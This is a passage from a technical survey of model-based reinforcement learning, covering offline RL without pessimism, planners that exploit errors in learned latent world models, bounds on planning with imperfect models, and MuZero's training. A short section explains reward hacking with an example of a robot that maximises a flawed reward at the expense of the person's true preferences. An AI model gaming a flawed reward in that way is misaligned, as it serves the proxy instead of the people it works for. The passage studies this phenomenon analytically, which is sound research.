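If short rollouts cause much of the trouble, another solution is to lengthen them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, by Tianwei Ni and colleagues, does this and also argues, more fundamentally, that pessimism is the wrong way to handle uncertainty when the data are poor.

Their example is a choice between two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays of machine A, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on this data vary about ten times as much for machine B as for A, so with a large enough penalty the agent always plays A. Their alternative treats each model in the ensemble as a possible environment and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. This agent tries B for a while and then settles on whichever machine pays out more. If it needs ten trial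 plays out of 100, it wins an average of 46 times when B pays out 10% of the time and 90 times when B pays out 90% of the time, compared with 50 from always playing A.

The full algorithm, NEUBAY, uses 100 models and follows a single one throughout each rollout. A rollout ends when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY does not penalise reaching this point, and its critic estimates the remaining return. Without normalisation inside the networks, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps. Normalising the values inside each network limits how far a single step can move the state, so the predictions drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. With this change, a quarter of the rollouts on most tasks ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

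The long rollouts were essential. With a stricter limit on disagreement, which cut rollouts short, the average score on D4RL's 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic's estimates were far too high. This supports the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues. The effect of adding a penalty was less clear:

| Penalty coefficient | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
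| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

NeoRL is a similar benchmark with data from less varied behaviour. The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings were tuned for that version. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Hopper's medium data, for example, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

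NEUBAY shows that an offline method can be competitive without pessimism, but not that pessimism is generally a mistake. The best pessimistic method still scored higher on average, with 83.6 on the D4RL robots and 73.3 on NeoRL. NEUBAY did well with poor or fairly varied data, and worse with narrow data from decent policies. On a set of maze tasks it scored 28.8 against 64.9, though adding penalties lowered its score further. It also needs a setting where it is acceptable for the agent to experiment after deployment. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalty back.

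*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's construction but gives the halt state a reward of zero, so halting deters the policy only if it could have received reward by continuing. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalties on single transitions are harmful when the uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. Its method instead treats the whole dynamics model as uncertain and includes this uncertainty in the policy's objective.

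A pessimistic policy collects little useful data once it is deployed. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) address this in *Escaping Offline Pessimism* by rewarding the agent for going to the edge of the well-modelled region, where uncertainty is moderate. With a simple version of this reward, the agent can go to the edge and stay in one spot, so they added a second reward for moving along the edge. This worked in a two-dimensional navigation task, where a formula gave the agent the exact uncertainty at every point.

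## Latent world models where longer planning gives worse plans

MOPO and MOReL need rewards to score a plan. With many newer models, the planner instead gets an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome looks like it, so one model can serve many goals without retraining. With several of these models, continuing the search can turn a plan that works into one that fails.

### Planning towards an image

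Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used DINOv2, an existing image network, to turn each camera frame into a latent state. They kept this encoder fixed and trained a second network, the predictor, on recorded trajectories. It predicts the next latent state from recent ones and an action. If ẑ_T is the predicted latent state at the end of a plan and z_g is the latent state of the goal image, the plan's predicted cost is

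‖ẑ_T − z_g‖².

CEM then searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. On the Wall task, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM replanned as it went and reached the goal in 96% of tests.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor together. To stop the two networks from making prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state, the training also pushes the latent states to spread out like a Gaussian. Their model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large image networks. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, call this family of models JEPA-WMs. They compared four search methods, two of which use gradients, and recommend CEM for simulated navigation and real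 robot arms.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

Most benchmarks for these models let the agent replan, so they don't show how often a single search ends in a bad plan. Tian and colleagues ran one 30-iteration CEM search per problem. In each iteration, CEM sampled 300 sequences of 25 actions and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After every iteration, theyes executed the current plan, which was the mean of that distribution, from the starting state.

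On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 planning iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, calculated from the image of where the agent ended up, rose after iteration 11. Boney and colleagues had seen a similar divergence on the half-cheetah.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't, by analogy with images optimised to fool a classifier. They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems its final plan fails to solve, among those it solved at some iteration. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which resembles CEM but updates its distribution with a weighted average of the samples.

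| Task | Planner and model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
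| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Reacher has a two-jointed arm, and TwoRoom is similar to Wall.

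The adversarial rate can overstate the harm from longer search. It counts a problem as solved if any of 30 successive plans succeeds, so plans that fluctuated around the same quality would also give a positive rate. On Cube, CEM's final plans failed on 25 problems it had solved earlier, but its success rate fell only from 68% at its best iteration to 64% at the end. The steep fall in the success rate on Wall is much stronger evidence that longer search does harm.

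On Wall, Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidate plans from the same CEM iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, about 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so more than half of the predicted difference CEM was selecting on was model error. This is probably because the remaining candidates were so similar by then that their true costs differed little.

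### Why the model's own scores miss the failures

One remedy would be to detect bad plans and reject them. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could do this on problems that CEM had already solved, by separating later plans that failed from those that still worked. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for random scores.

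| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The search selects plans whose predicted final state looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. The predicted final states were as close to the training data as real frames are for all but one of the failing plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube. A check for unfamiliar states therefore misses nearly all of these plans, even though their actions would not lead to the predicted states.

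The actions themselves were slightly more informative on Wall, where failing plans often included actions larger than any in the training data. The share of such actions predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.63 on Wall but only 0.56 on Cube, because just 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range.

### Wrong positions in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the released training data. DINO-WM learns from both images and the agent's recorded positions. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned this mismatch, and its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same mistake.

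The recorded positions imply that actions adding up to 10 move the agent 10 units, but in the simulator they move it 20. The failing plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 84% success with corrected positions and 42% with the original ones, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

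More recordings with the same mistake would not have removed this error. The models in an ensemble trained on those recordings would probably share it, which may be why penalizing disagreement between them helped less than correcting the data. Tian and colleagues did not find a similar cause for the failures on Cube or Reacher.

### Reading the actions back

Their own remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. They trained a small network on real data to infer the agent's action between two consecutive latent states. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if they differ from the planned actions.

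DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM predict one latent state for every block of five actions, so the network cannot recover the individual actions. For example, if an agent moves along a line, the action sequences (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) both take it two units forward. The check therefore compares only the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom, the network's estimates explained 96% of the variance in these sums, while a network trained to recover single actions did no better than guessing their average.

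Let g be the network, s(a_t) the sum of the actions in block t, and H the number of blocks. The mismatch of a plan a is

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²,

and the planner minimises

ĉ(a) + β (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) r(a),

where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. The ratio puts both terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to add more to a bad plan's cost, relative to a good one, than the model's error takes off.

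The table compares success rates after 30 iterations without replanning:

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Clipping actions to the range of the data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty for ensemble disagreement | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Reading back single actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
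| Retraining on corrected positions | 82% | not applicable | not applicable |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the failing plans used oversized actions, but it left the adversarial rate on Cube at 16%. Sequences of ordinary actions can also make the model's predictions wrong. Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose the iteration for early stopping, but even stopping at the best iteration for the test problems did worse than the check.

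The check raised the success rate of all seven planners with adversarial rates of 14% or more, five of them significantly. The largest improvement was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, where the success rate rose from 56% to 94%. On Reacher it rose only from 37% to 41%, perhaps because the effects of joint torques do not simply add up within a block. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and with JEPA-WM on PushT the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

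Even with the check, longer search can make plans worse. On Wall, doubling the number of iterations to 60 lowered the success rate from 76% to 65%, possibly because the planner now optimises against both networks and starts to find plans that exploit errors in both. The strength β must also be chosen, and Tian and colleagues did this by executing plans for about 50 separate problems.

Replanning can hide the problem. The standard Wall test stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse, and lets the agent plan again. Under these rules, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, about the same as with the check (89%). Replanning was less effective on Cube, where CEM reached 70% with replanning alone and 81% with the check added.

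### Retraining against the planner

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tried to fix the model instead of the planner. They worked mainly with DINO-WM and a search that uses gradients to adjust all the actions at once. On the PointMaze task, this search lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, while CEM had almost no gap between the two. They concluded that CEM appears more robust to model error. But PointMaze is one of the two tasks where Tian and colleagues later found that CEM with DINO-WM lost no solved problems, so the small gap may be due more to the task than to CEM.

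Agrawal and colleagues had two explanations for the gap. The search might reach latent states missing from the training data, or the predicted cost might vary so irregularly with the actions that the search gets stuck in misleading low points. They designed one remedy for each:

- Online world modelling repeatedly runs the planner, executes its plans in the simulator and retrains the model on what actually happened.
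- Adversarial world modelling makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error as much as possible. It then trains the model to predict the original next state despite these changes, which makes its predictions vary more smoothly.

Online world modelling is close to the data aggregation that Ibarz and colleagues recommend, and seems the more natural cure for model exploitation. It did much worse. The figures are success rates with replanning:

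| Task | Gradient search, original model | After online modelling | After adversarial modelling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial modelling also narrowed the gap between predicted and true cost, while online modelling did not. With adversarial modelling, the gradient search matched or beat CEM on most tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues inferred that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that smoothness matters more for gradient search.

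The comparison is somewhat uneven, because adversarial modelling used more trajectories on PushT and PointMaze and twice as many training passes on Wall. Each success rate also comes from only 50 trials. Still, it is surprising that online modelling brought no improvement at all on two tasks, since its retraining data came from the planner's own plans. Agrawal and colleagues found that online modelling left the predicted cost on PushT about as irregular as before, while adversarial modelling made it smoother.

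### Dream-MPC and TD-MPC2

Some other agents that plan in latent space show less sign of exploitation. TD-MPC2, by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, learns to predict rewards and values as well as latent states. At every step it uses MPPI to plan only three steps ahead, and a value function estimates the return after that. To give the search a good starting point, TD-MPC2 takes 24 of the 512 candidate sequences from a policy prior, a learned policy that proposes promising actions, and reuses the previous step's solution.

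*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared TD-MPC2 with its policy acting without planning. Planning raised the average score on eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks from 367 to 657, so the search was doing more than exploiting model errors.

The paper's own method, Dream-MPC, searches far less than TD-MPC2, using 15 model predictions per step instead of 9,216. It takes five candidate sequences from the policy, improves each with a single gradient step, and executes the first action of the best one. It also subtracts a penalty when several value networks disagree. Adding the same penalty to TD-MPC2 hurt TD-MPC2's performance. On a task where a humanoid has to reach a point with its hand, the score fell from 5,037 to 399.

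To test for model exploitation, Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upright. They used a version of Dream-MPC built on Dreamer, with 15-step rollouts and no uncertainty penalty. The differences were small throughout training, which they attribute to the short rollouts and to replanning at every step.

The test covers only one task, and the search was so limited that it was unlikely to find errors. This version also scored only 147 out of 1,000 on Acrobot, so the result provides little evidence of whether predictions stay accurate for highly successful behaviour. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

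TD-MPC2's value function learns to evaluate the policy prior, but the planner chooses the actions that generate the training data. On a task where a simulated dog has to run, the value function overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them by the end. BMPC, a variant that trains the policy to imitate the planner, had smaller errors.

### What separates the planners that fail

Longer search can be harmful on one task and harmless on another, even with the same type of model and the same planner. With longer search, DINO-WM with CEM lost half of its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT. The difficulty of the physics does not explain the difference, since PushT involves contact between objects and Wall is simple navigation. The failures on Wall came mainly from a particular error that made bad plans look better than good ones, and that the search could reach. Correcting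 this error nearly eliminated the failures.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to whether such an error exists. When Tian and colleagues recalibrated LeWM's internal normalisation on TwoRoom, the model's error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) argues that a planner is limited by the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers.

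Such gaps can occur even close to the training data. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searches for small changes to recorded actions that bring the model's prediction closer to the recorded outcome than the real actions do. Such changes were common in several settings, and executing the altered actions led to different outcomes. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) addresses this kind of risk by also comparing the predicted physical arrangement with the goal and restricting the final actions to an allowed set.

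Some planners fail instead because distance in latent space is a bad measure of progress. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that on TwoRoom, latent distance stops growing once the agent is about 80 units from the goal and shrinks beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal can therefore reduce the latent distance to it, even if every prediction is right. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports 16 TwoRoom problems that a planner failed with a perfect predictor. It solved 11 of them with the learned predictor, possibly because prediction errors happened to lower the predicted latent distance for plans that made progress. This problem is less relevant to the Wall result, where the true latent distance rose while the predicted one fell.

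The amount of search and its starting point also seem to matter. On Wall, each plan came from 9,000 sampled sequences, with no policy to keep the search near sensible behaviour, and the agent carried out the whole plan without observing the state again. Dream-MPC makes one small improvement to a policy's actions and then observes the real state. When Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy's proposals with random ones and searched much more, the score on a humanoid running task fell from 531 to 7, though random sequences may be too poor a starting point with so many joints to control. Even with the policy, more gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered the score on some tasks, whereas MuZero gets stronger with longer search.

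## What has been proved about planning with an imperfect model

In the experiments so far, planners exploited some models severely and others hardly at all. Theorists have tried to predict how much return a planner can lose when its model is wrong by a known amount, and how accurate a model must be for planning with it to be safe.

### The simulation lemma

The oldest of these results limits the gap between a policy's predicted return η̂(π) and its true return η(π). It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who needed it to study exploration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly. Let δ be the model's worst-case transition error, meaning the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions over all states and actions. Then every policy satisfies

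|η̂(π) − η(π)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other from the future reward that each error can affect. MBPO's first bound has the same form.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, pointed out that the usual proof overcounts compounding error, as MBPO's does. They tracked the overlap between the predicted and real state distributions instead. If δ is 0.01, each step preserves at least 99% of whatever overlap remains, so at least 37% is left after 100 steps. This gives

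|η̂(π) − η(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

With γ at 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, and the two bounds compare as follows:

| Worst-case error δ | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No smaller bound holds for every environment with a given δ and γ. Suppose that in the real environment the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has probability δ at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The gap then equals the tight bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes that improvement has to come from training models differently, because a finer analysis of the same errors cannot produce a smaller bound.

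A planner that finds the best policy in its model loses at most twice this gap compared with the policy that is actually best. In the worst case, the model overestimates the value of the chosen policy by the full gap and underestimates the value of the best policy by the same amount. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) notes that, by the same reasoning, a planner is certain to pick the best option if that option leads all others by more than twice the error in their values.

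This limit holds however hard the planner searches, because the gap already accounts for the policy the model misjudges most. The earlier examples with normally distributed errors had no such limit. But with δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the limit on the loss is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

### Why some pair of policies is nearly always in the wrong order

A model can misjudge every return and still lead to good decisions if it ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by ranking. A model and the real environment are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

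η(π) > η(π′) and η̂(π′) > η̂(π).

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, the model is exploitable unless all the policies have the same return in the model, all have the same return in reality, or the policies rank in the same order in both.

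The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the true return and the predicted return each have a gradient, the direction of change that raises that return fastest. Suppose that raising the probability of an action in one state by a small unit adds 10 to the true return and 9 to the predicted return, and that raising the probability of an action in a second state by the same unit adds 9 to the true return and 10 to the predicted return. The two gradients are only about 6 degrees apart. Yet raising the first probability by one unit and lowering the second by one unit adds 1 to the true return and subtracts 1 from the predicted return, so the new policy ranks above the old one by true return but below it by predicted return.

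Such a change exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, so the only way to rule one out is for the gradients to line up throughout the region. In a finite environment, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Because of this, gradients that line up throughout one small region line up everywhere, and the model ranks all policies correctly.

Reversed pairs can also occur among policies a planner might choose. The theorem applies to policies within some small margin of the best return, because this set includes an open region: a slight change to the best policy's probabilities lowers the return only slightly. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which include an open region too. If a policy must give one action in each state at least 99% probability, that probability can still vary between 99% and 100%.

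The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, which is much weaker than proving that a planner will end up with the worse policy. In the example above, a planner that follows the gradient of the predicted return also raises the true return, at over 99% of the fastest possible rate. It would have to move almost at right angles to that gradient to lower the true return. The theorem also doesn't quantify the return lost to a reversal.

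The result also doesn't show where the reversals are. In their later paper on RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues call exploitation essentially unavoidable but say that in practice it is concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high. This claim fits the experiments with MOPO and MOReL better than it fits DINO-WM's failures on Wall, which came from a mistake in the recorded data.

The theorem does not apply to a planner that compares a finite list of policies. If the model's error on the return of every policy on the list is less than half the smallest difference between any two unequal true returns, the model will never rank a worse policy above a better one.

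### The link to reward hacking

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking occurs when an agent maximises a flawed reward function and performs poorly under the true one. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a person wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned, and values them equally. A robot rewarded only for the attic prefers cleaning it to cleaning both other rooms, which reverses the person's preference. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the person's preferences.

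The proof of the corresponding inevitability theorem for rewards relied on the return being a linear function of the rewards. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing a transition alters which states the agent visits at every later step. The gradient argument doesn't require linearity, so it covers both rewards and transitions.

Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Given a reversed pair of policies π and π′, we can define a new reward in the real environment that gives each state and action a value equal to how much more often π′ visits it than π does, with later visits discounted. Policy π′ is better under this reward, even though π is better under the original one. The construction is formal, since the new reward needn't resemble anything a designer would write.

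An error in the reward function can't always be reproduced by an error in the dynamics model. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for pressing one of two buttons, whatever state it is in. A mistaken reward function can lead the agent to press the wrong button, but a mistaken dynamics model can't, because the reward doesn't depend on which state the agent reaches.

The two problems also differ for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward function has a non-constant, unhackable substitute that ranks the policies differently, given a minor extra condition that the later paper added. No such guarantee exists for dynamics models. The counterexample has three policies, one that earns a reward at every step, one that sometimes does, and one that never does. Every possible model ranks them in that order. None of these models is exploitable, so the example doesn't show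 that exploitation is a risk with finite sets.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a looser version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable only if it reverses some pair of policies and the two differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality.

The simulation lemma then gives a condition for safety. Let B be the tight bound on the gap between predicted and true return. Going from reality to the model shifts each policy's return by at most B, so it can change the difference between two policies by at most 2B. A reversal that exceeds ε on both sides needs a change of more than 2ε, which is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon

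H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most H, a safe horizon that depends on the tolerance ε and the model's worst-case error δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, δ must be about 0.0001. A simpler approximation, √(ε/δ), gives 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second.

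A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows. A tolerance of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at 11 steps but only 1% at 100 steps. If the tolerance is 10% of the largest possible return, the error at 100 steps can be about 0.0011, roughly ten times what a tolerance of 1 allows.

Under this guarantee, the planner can still lose more than ε, because the predicted returns of both policies can each be off by ε. If ε = 1, for example, a policy that looks better by 0.1 can be worse by 1.9.

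The formula can't be improved without knowing more about the environment, but the worst case it covers is extreme. It is an environment with two actions, one safe and one that risks a permanent loss of reward, where the model has them the wrong way round. Typical models may do much better. The paper compares its bounds with the actual reversals for three models of a small environment with three states, where the effective horizon is 10 and the policies mix two actions in the same proportion in every state:

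| Error δ | Largest actual reversal | Limit from the safe horizon | Limit from the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |

No return can exceed 10 here, so the rule of thumb is useless for errors this large. The model with the largest error has a much smaller reversal than the second. The reversal depends on whether the errors favour the wrong policies, which δ doesn't measure.

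Because δ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, a single bad prediction for a state the agent never visits can make it large. MBPO's bounds are less demanding, since they average the error over states the agent visits. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic model, such as a maze, δ treats each prediction as either right or entirely wrong. One mistake anywhere makes δ equal to 1, and the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 falls to two steps. δ also includes errors that have no effect on the return, which matters for models like MuZero's that only have to get rewards and values right.

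The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots. For continuous states and deterministic dynamics, *On Training in Imagination* proves a version of the simulation lemma that measures how far the predicted state is from the real one. It requires γL(1 + K) < 1, where L limits how much the dynamics can amplify a small difference and K limits how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. If the dynamics amplify differences by 10% per step, as in the earlier example of compounding error, γ must be below 0.91 even for a policy that ignores the state, so the effective horizon is less than 11 steps.

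### Planning with a shorter horizon than the task

The task fixes the discount factor that determines the true return, but a planner can use a smaller one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed why this can help even when computation is free. Let γ* be the task's discount factor and γ the planner's, with n samples of every state-action pair, S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − p, the planner's loss is at most

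(γ* − γ)/((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2SA·N(γ)/p)/(2n)).

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it shrinks as γ rises towards γ*. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. N(γ) is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of dynamics. If there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, the one that always takes the largest immediate reward. For γ close enough to 1, the number is typically at least A^(S−2), which is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when there are ten states and two actions. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from, and more chances to fit the noise in a small sample.

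They tested this on 1,000 random environments of that size, with a task discount of 0.99 and between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best planning discount was on average well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data grew. The bound predicts this pattern but is much larger than the measured losses, which were a few points out of 100. With 25 samples of each state-action pair, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the loss is below 99.7.

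The safe horizon formula also gives a shorter horizon for a worse model, but it leaves out the loss in the first term. A planner that looks 11 steps ahead in a 100-step task may be safe from large reversals within those 11 steps and still miss most of the reward.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a way to choose the discount from recorded data alone. They fitted a model to two thirds of the data, planned in it with each candidate discount, and scored the resulting policies in a second model fitted to the remaining third. They repeated this with each third held out and chose the discount with the best average score. This did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every sample size, although a model fitted to so little data can give biased scores.

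### Planner overfitting

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to any restriction on which policies the planner can choose. The loss is at most the performance lost by excluding better policies, plus twice the model's largest error on the policies that remain. Allowing more policies can only lower the first part and raise the second. The KL penalties in Dreamer 4 and in Kieto's system can be seen as such restrictions, since they keep the policy near a starting policy that already works.

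Arumugam and colleagues also tried restricting the planner by having it assume that the agent would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder for a policy to depend on a precise sequence of errors. On the same kind of random environments, a moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew. The results resembled those for shorter horizons so closely that they suspect a common cause, since random actions make distant states less predictable and so give them less weight.

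They also varied the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a target. They trained a model on 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, then used it to train policies with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies kept scoring higher in the model, but beyond about 250 units they scored lower in the real game. The model may have been too small to represent the dynamics accurately, since it had only two hidden layers of 32 units each. A shortage of data is probably not the main reason, because the training set contained eight million steps.

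Planning too far ahead can reduce reward even when the planner has an exact simulator. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a benchmark with too many states to plan exactly. UCT estimates the value of each action from a limited number of simulated trajectories, so its errors come from sampling rather than from a learned model. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision, an intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

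## How MuZero learns a model for search, and how well it plays

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) present it as the successor to AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches with an exact simulator of the game, whereas MuZero isn't given the rules and has to learn from its own games what its moves lead to. MuZero also plays Atari video games from the screen images.

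MuZero's model predicts the reward for a move, the value of the resulting position, and which moves are worth considering there. It does not predict what the board or screen will look like. David Silver, who led the team, told Fortune (2020) that MuZero was free to make up its own "internal fiction about how the world works", as long as the fiction matched reality when MuZero used it.

### The model and its training

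The model consists of three functions, which MuZero trains together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Go it takes the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 frames and actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and gives the next latent state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and gives a value and a policy prior, which is a probability for each move.

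To look ahead, MuZero applies h once to the real position and then g once for each imagined move. In Go, each latent state is a 19-by-19 grid with 256 numbers at every point, about 92,000 in total. This is more than enough to store the whole board, but the training doesn't require MuZero to do so.

For training, MuZero plays games against itself and keeps the most recent million. It picks a recorded position, applies h, and then applies g five times, using the five moves it actually played next. This gives six latent states, one for the real position and five for the steps after it. At each of them, training compares the model's outputs with what happened in the recorded game:

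| Output | Target in board games | Target in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prior p | share of visits each move received in MuZero's search | the same |
| Value v | final result of the game | next ten rewards, plus the search's value estimate after them |
| Reward r | none | reward the game gave |

If π, z and u are the targets for the policy, value and reward, the loss for a position at time t is

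Σ_{k=0..5} [ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, v_k)] + Σ_{k=1..5} ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + c‖θ‖².

In board games, ℓ_v is the squared error (z − v)² and there is no reward term. The policy loss ℓ_p is a cross-entropy, which is large when the prior assigns low probability to moves the search favoured. The last term penalises large network weights θ.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no term in MuZero's loss gives the transition itself a target. The dynamics function g is trained only through its effect on the other predictions. For example, the gradient from an error in the value at the fifth step passes back through all five applications of g that led to it.

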